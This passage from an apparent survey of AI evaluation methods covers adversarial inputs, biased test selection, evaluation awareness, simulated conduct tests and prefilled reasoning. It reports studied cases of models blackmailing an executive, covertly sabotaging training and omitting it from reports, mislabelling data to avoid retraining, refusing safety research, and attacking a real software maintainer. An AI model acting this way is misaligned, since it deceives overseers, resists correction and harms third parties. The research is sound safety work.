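People therefore rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw. Even these rates somewhat overstate the damage done by the attacks, because an example survived only if at least four of five people chose the original answer, and people disagree about unedited sentences too. Individual accuracy on unedited items ranged from 80% to 89%, depending on the task. If people's errors were independent, between about 9% and 25% of unedited items would also fail the rule.

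Language models can now write adversarial inputs. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automated methods whose output reads naturally, stays close to the original in meaning, and causes errors in other language models as well as the one under attack. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses meaning-preserving attacks to elicit hallucinations. A user could plausibly send such a fluent rewording, so a perturbation can be both synthetic and naturalistic. But because the search selects wordings that cause errors, its success rate is not the error rate on ordinary rewordings. Testers could estimate that rate with paraphrases they had not selected for causing errors.

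### Hard photographs chosen with one network

A search can also select from existing inputs without altering them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs in 200 categories and discarding those that ResNet-50 networks could recognise. They tested ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if a network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and chose 80 dragonfly photographs by hand. The full set has 7,500 photographs.

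Because these inputs are real photographs, there is no need to argue that they could occur. The failures also suggest causes, such as networks associating snow with shovels, or hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. But the scores depend heavily on how the photographs were selected. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, compared with about 90% for people, while ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on standard photographs from the same categories. The low score shows that these photographs are hard for this type of network, but it gives little information about the network's usual error rate.

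Selection also distorts comparisons. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, including 50 that both get wrong. On a test made from the photographs A misclassified, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A test made from B's errors reverses the result. A third network would probably score lower the more its errors overlapped with those of the network used for selection.

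This could account for part of the gap on ImageNet-A between ResNet-152 (6.1%) and DeiT-base (28.2%). ResNet-152 is a deeper relative of ResNet-50, while DeiT-base is a transformer with a quite different design. Image size may also matter. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that improved ResNets came much closer to DeiT when given larger images, perhaps because the objects in ImageNet-A are small.

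The bias also affects text. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined two datasets that people had written while trying to fool a model. Questions written against stronger models were harder for every model, but the target model's score fell disproportionately. Kelly and colleagues used five models instead of one to select the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, which spreads the bias across the models but does not remove it.

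### When somebody wants the model to fail

Unlikely inputs matter much more when somebody is looking for them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a security test should state what the attacker wants, what they know about the system and which inputs they can submit. The researchers distinguish five rules for these inputs.

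| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | A common assumption in research on defences |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds genuine | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant while its owner listens |
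| Anything that contains a required payload | Malware that must still work |
| Anything at all | A visitor typing to the shop's assistant |

Gilmer and colleagues say that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. In their example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match doesn't need to make invisible changes to evade detection, because viewers who want to watch for free will accept a cropped picture. A detection model could therefore resist every change within a small ε and still miss the stream.

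The shop is an even simpler case. A visitor who wants a double refund can send any string, so the objections to TextFooler's edits matter little here. Those objections undermine the claim that a model misreads equivalent sentences, but a string that gets the double refund loses the shop money whatever it means.

Attacks on safety training similarly search for inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. An average over ordinary requests could easily miss such inputs. The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train the model on them. But a model on a public website usually faces attackers who can study it and adapt.

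### Sentences on which models disagree

Search is also useful outside of attacks, because two models can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still work differently. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed 100 English speakers pairs of sentences and asked which sentence in each pair they were more likely to encounter. They compared the answers with the probabilities nine language models assigned to the sentences. The models ranged from simple ones based on word-sequence counts to GPT-2.

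They first used 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit. On average, two models agreed on 84.5% of these pairs, and the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. None fell significantly below the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given that people disagree with each other.

The researchers then selected 360 pairs of real sentences on which two models disagreed. Six of the nine models now fell significantly below the ceiling. Finally, they made synthetic pairs by replacing words in a real sentence *n* to get a new sentence *s*:

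minimise *p*₁(*s*), subject to *p*₂(*s*) ≥ *p*₂(*n*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities from the two models. The first model must find the new sentence as unlikely as possible, while the second must find it at least as likely as the original. On these pairs, every model except GPT-2 fell significantly below the ceiling. RoBERTa and ELECTRA had passed both tests with real sentences.

GPT-2 also had flaws. It gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence. A model of human language judgements should recognise that few people would ever write the first.

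The accuracy figures do not apply to ordinary sentences. When two models disagree about a sentence pair, each person's choice matches exactly one of them, so the two models' average accuracy on these pairs is always 50%. The comparison is fairer than one on ImageNet-A because the same number of sentence pairs came from every pair of models and no single model was the target. The ranking still depends on which models were included, and all nine are now old.

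## Realistic and artificial scenarios in tests of AI conduct

A perturbation can also change a whole situation. Suppose the shop lets its assistant read company email and edit sales records. In a test, the assistant learns that another model will replace it tonight because it grants too many refunds. It also finds that it could alter the refund figures before the manager sees them. Deleting the sentence about the replacement gives a second scenario, and the two form a minimal pair. If the assistant alters the figures only when it faces replacement, the threat is the likely cause.

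Running this test in a real shop would put the shop's records at risk, so another AI model usually simulates the manager, the mailbox and the software. The model being tested may detect that the situation is invented.

### Varying one fact at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds scenarios from interchangeable parts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 would secretly sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Each scenario combines four factors.

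- The research motivation is the behaviour that the research should change in some AI model. Safety-related motivations include making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and general ones include making it better at maths.
- The research activity is the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious outputs.
- A replacement threat is present if the model to be changed is the assistant itself, and absent if it is a different model.
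- Autonomy is whether the assistant works alone or together with a user.

Souly and colleagues ran the scenarios in a modified version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, reads a description of the scenario and improvises the user's messages and the results of the tested model's commands. Only the descriptions are minimal pairs, because the auditor can add other differences. It was instructed to look for misconduct, and it sometimes turned a harmless task about improving maths into one about doing pupils' homework for them, which some models refused. When the researchers removed the pressure to find misconduct, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

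The tests found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Without confirmed cases, we can't tell from these results whether any of the four factors makes sabotage more likely.

The factors were more informative about refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research but refused general research much less often. Removing the replacement threat made no overall difference. In real use, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format text for the study itself because it objected to research that involved deception, which slightly supports the finding about safety research. But the models also more often mentioned that they might be in a test in the safety scenarios, so some refusals may have been responses to a suspected test rather than to the research.

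### How models recognise a test

To check their simulation, Souly and colleagues took logs of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a model summarise each task. They ran the same tasks in the simulation, then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time.

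That result covers only ordinary coding tasks. The models still recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests, often reasoning that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from suspicion caused by the task. Suspicion caused by the task does little harm if the same tasks are equally common in real use, since the model would be suspicious there too. That condition is hard to meet for high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models.

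A later and larger study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, used 297 scenarios and newer models. It again found no spontaneous sabotage, although most models sometimes continued sabotage that the testers had planted in the transcript. When asked, all the models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use.

### How suspicion changes the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. A model that suspects someone is judging its conduct may behave better than it would in use, so the test can miss a failure. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, where the model concludes that the people and systems around it are not real. Such a model may do things it would not do to a real person,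 which produces a false alarm. A contrived plot can also cause a false alarm even when the model suspects nothing, by removing every honest way out and so creating a dilemma that real assistants would hardly ever face.

The best-known scenario of this kind comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. Claude Opus 4 handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. In one version, the prompt told the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

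A gap this large makes the overall rate hard to interpret. If *a* is the share of runs that the model takes for a test, the measured rate of misconduct is

*m* = *a* · *r*ₜ + (1 − *a*) · *r*ᵣ,

where *r*ₜ is the rate in runs it takes for a test and *r*ᵣ the rate in runs it takes for real. With the blackmail figures, *m* is 45% if the model recognises a fifth of the runs as tests and 16% if it recognises four fifths. A later model could therefore look much safer only because it recognises tests more often.

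The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% does not prove that the belief caused the conduct, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote about whether the situation was real. It may have been more likely to write that the situation was real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing at random which runs mention a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) compared runs with and without one added line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The task offered an easy way to cheat. The line lowered the cheating rate from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for its successor, Fable 5.2. peralice calls the work tentative and chose this line because it had been the most informative change in earlier experiments. The line might also have reduced cheating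 by hinting that shortcuts count against the model, not only by revealing a test.

In some tests, models are now often aware that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but hardly estimates how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

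A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it can recognise an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. These figures measure how well the model recognises evaluations and how often it says so, but not how often awareness affected its behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening.

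### Scenarios found by looking for failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the blackmail study with new simulations. They thought up situations in which an agent could do harm, ran them in Petri and revised them to find failures. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, the model is the research agent on a project that will remove another model's capacity for introspection. The research agent has objected, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the training job appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It left this out of its report and admitted it only when the lead asked directly. Among the other eleven models,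 only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run.

Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so, as with ImageNet-A, selection makes the comparison between models weaker than it looks. Selection can't fully explain the differences, since Opus 4.5 never acted covertly. But a model with no covert runs out of 20 could still have a true rate of covert action as high as 16%.

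Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned a possible test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is far too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign that suspecting a test made the model behave better, as it seemed to in the blackmail scenario.

Lynch and colleagues built the study's most tightly controlled minimal pair without a simulated company. They gave a model 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction for ethical reasons, for example because the work would support mass surveillance. The model had to label whether Sonnet followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". One sentence in the prompt stated how the developer would use the labels. In the standard version, training would discourage whatever the model labelled non-compliant, and in the reversed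 version, whatever it labelled compliant. A third version left the sentence out. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels in 90 calls.

| Model | Standard | Reversed | No sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 3.3 | not given here |

The reversed sentence is a matched baseline with about the same length and subject as the standard one, so neither extra wording nor the mention of training can explain the gap. The models apparently gave wrong labels to keep the refusals from being trained away, and some wrote this in their reasoning.

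Models from other companies had mislabelling rates of 1.1% to 14.4% in the standard version, but Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to care about. The result also depends on the test's settings. Opus 4.8 at first scored only 50.0% because it often ran out of space for its reasoning before giving a label.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its replies then contained no valid label, mostly because the model declined to give one. A tester who counted only wrong labels would think the problem was nearly solved, even though a company using the model would be missing three quarters of the labels it needed.

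### Making simulations more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measure realism by asking the model under test. They show a copy of it one simulated transcript *s* and one transcript *d* from real use, and ask it to rank them by realism. If *P* is the set of pairs, the realism win rate is

*W* = (1/|*P*|) Σ **1**[*s* ranks above *d*],

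where the sum runs over all pairs in *P*. A model that cannot tell the two apart would give about 50%.

The win rate depends on how well the model judges realism. In a side experiment, the small model Haiku 4.5 ranked ordinary Petri transcripts above real ones 66% of the time. It evidently misjudged what real use looks like, so a high win rate can result from either a weak judge or a good simulation.

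Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two improvements. The first, critique refinement, spends more computation on every action by the auditor:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, and the auditor rewrites it.
3. Another copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. Each draft goes through steps 2 and 3 twice.
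4. The four surviving versions compete in a knockout, and the winner enters the transcript.

The second improvement, DISH, runs the model inside the actual software it is deployed in, such as Claude Code. Souly and colleagues had only imitated this software. With DISH, the system prompt and tool descriptions are real, but the auditor still invents what the tools return. The table shows win rates in percent. DISH has its own baseline because the researchers tested it only on coding scenarios.

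| Model under test | Petri | With critique refinement | Petri, coding only | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

The gains from DISH are statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining DISH with critique refinement worked best for every model on the coding scenarios and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%. All these rates are still far below 50%. Copies of the same model choose the auditor's actions and judge the finished transcripts, so part of the gain may come from matching what that model rates as realistic.

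*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper, puts the emphasis elsewhere. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed models with public weights on misconduct scenarios and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. By this account, a crude imitation of the shop's mailbox would arouse little suspicion if the assistant had to answer a complaint. A perfect imitation would arouse more if it contained both news of the assistant's replacement and the manager's secrets. The paper also reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking or situation, eliminated awareness even in capable models. Testers may therefore be creating some of the awareness with their own prompts. (Another approach is to suppress awareness by steering the model's activations,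 which can have side effects.)

The sabotage scenarios fit this account, since models recognised them by their high stakes even in a convincing environment. But a model that compares a simulation with real use can still tell them apart when the tasks are plausible. Ahlqvist and colleagues restarted 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message, so the simulated and real tasks were the same. Neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The two findings are compatible, because a model may be able to spot a simulation when asked and still not think about it during an ordinary task.

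### Realistic detail in hiring tests

Realistic details can also expose failures that a simpler test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had models decide which job applicants to interview. With simple prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated demographic groups about equally. The researchers then added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

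The bare test would have given false reassurance about the model's use by any employer who supplies such details. It is less clear why the details matter. An instruction to accept only the best candidates makes the decision stricter as well as more realistic. If a model interviews almost everybody, a small preference rarely changes who gets an interview, but under a strict standard it can decide borderline cases. Adding the details one at a time, with neutral text of the same length as a baseline, would help separate the effect of strictness from that of realism.

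### Simulations connected to real systems

In several incidents in 2026, the supposedly artificial part of a test was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

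UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, though it had allowed internet access deliberately. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

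Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether a mistaken belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 facts stating or suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary, with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When allowed to continue, however, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 facts. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

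Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when they continued from a summary, although in separate runs with the same information they answered that an attack would harm real people. The models may have known the attack would hurt someone and carried on, but the two arms of the experiment differ in more than whether the model acts or answers. A direct question draws attention to the facts in the summary, while a model that continues the task sees up to 50 turns of simulated results, which may contain signs of a simulation. The gap between answers and actions also depends on the question, and was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

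The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | harmful or out of bounds |
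| Opus 4.8 | 8 | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1 | harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | practical obstacles |

Both kinds of awareness make these figures harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than its rate on real systems. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Better recognition of tests could explain the newer models' low rates, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not credit them to better alignment. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not very reassuring either, because a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles that stopped it.

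The real incidents are a strong reason not to discard test runs in which the model states that its victims are simulated, because Mythos 5 made the same statement about a real person. Its reasons were often poor. For instance, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding tool that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation, though such a run does not show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

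### The limits of realism

Critique refinement makes an audit more realistic but uses much more of the budget per turn. With roughly the budget for one 30-turn refined audit, Ahlqvist and colleagues could run about 235 ordinary turns spread over several branches of the conversation. On Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audit but was less realistic. Branching is therefore better for finding failures, while refinement gives more confidence that a model is not behaving well just for the test.

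Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it tests. Refinement made the audits longer, more gradual and less blunt. In the original versions, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found documented wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and its score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Comparing the original and refined versions therefore mixes the effect of realism with the effect of a different plot. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite *Gram* (2026), a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut sabotage to near zero. That result alone does not separate the effects of the two changes.

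A scenario can be realistic for one use and not for another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the surrounding prompts, memory and tools, and *C* the users, tasks and oversight. In the paper's stress test, the same prompt for helping users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. A test of the shop's assistant in Claude Code would be realistic for programmers but reveal little about how the assistant treats customers.

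Testers must stage some events because waiting for them would take too long or cost too much. The rate of a failure in use is the probability that the situation arises times the probability that the model fails in it. A staged scenario estimates only the second, so testers also need an estimate of the first to forecast failures in use. If an assistant altered refund figures in 10% of staged runs, and one real session in 100,000 involved the same situation, a million sessions would produce about one such failure. A model that never fails in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1% in the scenarios tested.

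Real logs can supply some of the missing information, but only for situations that have already occurred. After its incidents, Anthropic screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Most of the transcripts came from other kinds of work that offered no opportunity for such incidents, so four in 481 million is not the failure rate for hacking tests with an accidental internet connection.

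## Edited reasoning and prefilled transcripts

Many interfaces also let a tester write the start of the model's reply, or whole earlier turns, which is called a prefill. A language model generates each token based on all the text so far, including its own earlier output, so it continues from a prefill as if it had written it. A prefill is readable like any other input, but it replaces something the model would have produced itself, as an edit to activations does. In the headphone case, the tester could begin the assistant's reply with "That purchase is too old to return, so" and see whether the model refuses the return or corrects the mistake.

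### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reaches its answer. It could be unfaithful if the model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this in two ways. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. They also had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the tested model continue from there.

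In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. An inserted sentence that changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning clearly influenced the model's answer. The model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model may have had little need to reason about the science questions, because it got 82% to 96% of them right without reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

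When inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and corrected it in the next sentence, in which case the reasoning did matter. Lanham and colleagues did not regard any single test as conclusive.

Inserted text is often off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write it at that point. Such text is a kind of off-distribution input, and the model may ignore it, correct it or treat it as someone else's writing.

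### Planting a misaligned past

Prefills are also useful for testing conduct because they put a model in the middle of misbehaviour that it would rarely begin. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used 500 machine-written transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or exfiltrating a model's weights. They cut off each transcript late in the misconduct and had the tested model take the next step.

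Recent models mostly declined to continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided doing so in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct to the user in under 10% of cases, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%. In a real deployment, a model that returned to its task without mentioning the misconduct would leave the user unaware of the damage.

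The high rates of stopping may not all reflect good conduct. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. A misaligned model could pass the test by stopping only when it recognised planted text, and it might also recognise the whole situation as a test (evaluation awareness). But the 88% figure has no control, because nobody has a collection of transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really misbehaved in these ways. Opus 4.5 may therefore disown all bad conduct, including its own.

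### Which models notice a prefill

To get a proper control, Wang and colleagues asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model made the same choice in all seven phrasings, so they knew its usual answer. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options and let the model continue. A model detects the insertion if it answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether any of the text was planted. It resists if it doesn't end up choosing the option the inserted text argued for, whether or not it detects anything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of planted texts that the model flags and the share of genuine texts that it accepts as its own, so guessing gives 50%.

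Three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash detected prefills at rates above chance. The other four models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never detected them. The table shows results for Opus 4.5 when the planted text opposed its usual preference. The middle column is for planted text that imitated examples of the model's own replies. Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text in this test.

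| Place of the planted text | Detected (%) | Detected after imitation (%) | Sign most often cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 6 | unusual structure |
| Start of the answer | 35 | 0 | style |
| An earlier turn | 9 | 0 | style |

The result in the first row partly reflects the test set-up. Testers cannot prefill a closed model's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the edited reasoning in the visible reply, between reasoning tags that Opus 4.5 rarely writes for casual questions. In another experiment, the testing software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. Removing these tags shifted its answers on ordinary chats by 24 percentage points. Testers can avoid this kind of clue by checking the exact text that reaches the model.

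These detection rates also depend on what the model is asked to do. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it detected about 95% of the planted reasoning. But when they asked models only to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the alteration, and they rarely did so.

Open models seem much less able to detect edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four such models that their reasoning might have been altered. Accuracy was usually just above chance, even when half the reasoning was missing, and was at chance without the warning. The models did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's, which suggests they were looking for oddities in general. They could often locate an irrelevant inserted step (42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one dataset)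 but almost never a paraphrased or deleted one.

A model can resist a prefill without detecting it. Opus 4.5 moved away from planted reasoning in 48.6% of cases, and across models resistance and detection were almost uncorrelated. Detection in the Claude models depended mainly on style, while resistance in every model depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. On questions about morality and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of planted reasoning, although its detection was close to chance. This makes it more plausible that many refusals to continue planted misconduct come from the model's values, but it doesn't establish why a model refused in any particular transcript.

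### Regenerating the reasoning

Resampling avoids foreign text by having the model write the alternative itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this method to find out which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its decision. To test a sentence *S*ᵢ:

1. Keep the reasoning before *S*ᵢ, delete everything from *S*ᵢ onwards, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Keep the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from *S*ᵢ, as judged by a text-similarity measure.
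3. Compare the outcomes of these runs with the outcomes when *S*ᵢ stays in place.

The importance of the sentence is the divergence between the two sets of outcomes,

importance(*S*ᵢ) = KL(*p*(outcome | *S*ᵢ replaced) ‖ *p*(outcome | *S*ᵢ kept)).

A model often returns to a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore also calculate importance using only runs in which the idea never returns. Suppose the shop's assistant, about to be replaced, reasons that "nobody checks these figures" and then alters the refund records. The results might be as follows, using invented counts.

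| Runs | Number | Records altered |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Sentence replaced by a different one | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| … and the idea returns later | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| … and the idea never returns | 20 | 3 (15%) |

In the other 40 regenerated runs, the new sentence meant the same as the old one, so the comparison excludes them. Comparing 60% with 55% gives an importance of only 0.005, while comparing 60% with 15% gives 0.43. The second figure could be too high, though, because the 20 runs in which the idea never returned are not a random sample. In some of them, the model may have avoided the idea because it had already chosen to act honestly.

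Macar and colleagues applied the method to the blackmail scenario described earlier, using four open-weight models. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. This is evidence that statements about survival don't drive the blackmail, but the threat of replacement could still matter, since the emails announcing it remain in the prompt.

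They also compared resampling with inserting sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The inserted sentences were handwritten, written by another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For resampling, the model generated many candidates at the same point, and they chose one with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour in some cases. Sentences written by an agent that could see the model's token probabilities were also less effective than resampled ones.

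The effects on the next few words varied more. The table shows how often, in percent, the added sentence had no visible effect and how often it changed the model's plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
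| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

Models ignored handwritten sentences more often than resampled ones in the blackmail scenario but less often in maths problems. The objection to handwritten edits is therefore strongest for decisions that depend on context, and it may apply less to Lanham and colleagues' tests on algebra. Resampled sentences may also work better partly because they refer to the plan at hand, unlike a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure".

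Resampling takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations for each of 50 sentences is 5,000 runs. It also can't show what would follow from a reasoning step the model almost never produces, so a tester who wants to know how a model behaves after a rare lapse still has to insert one.

### Hints the reasoning does not mention

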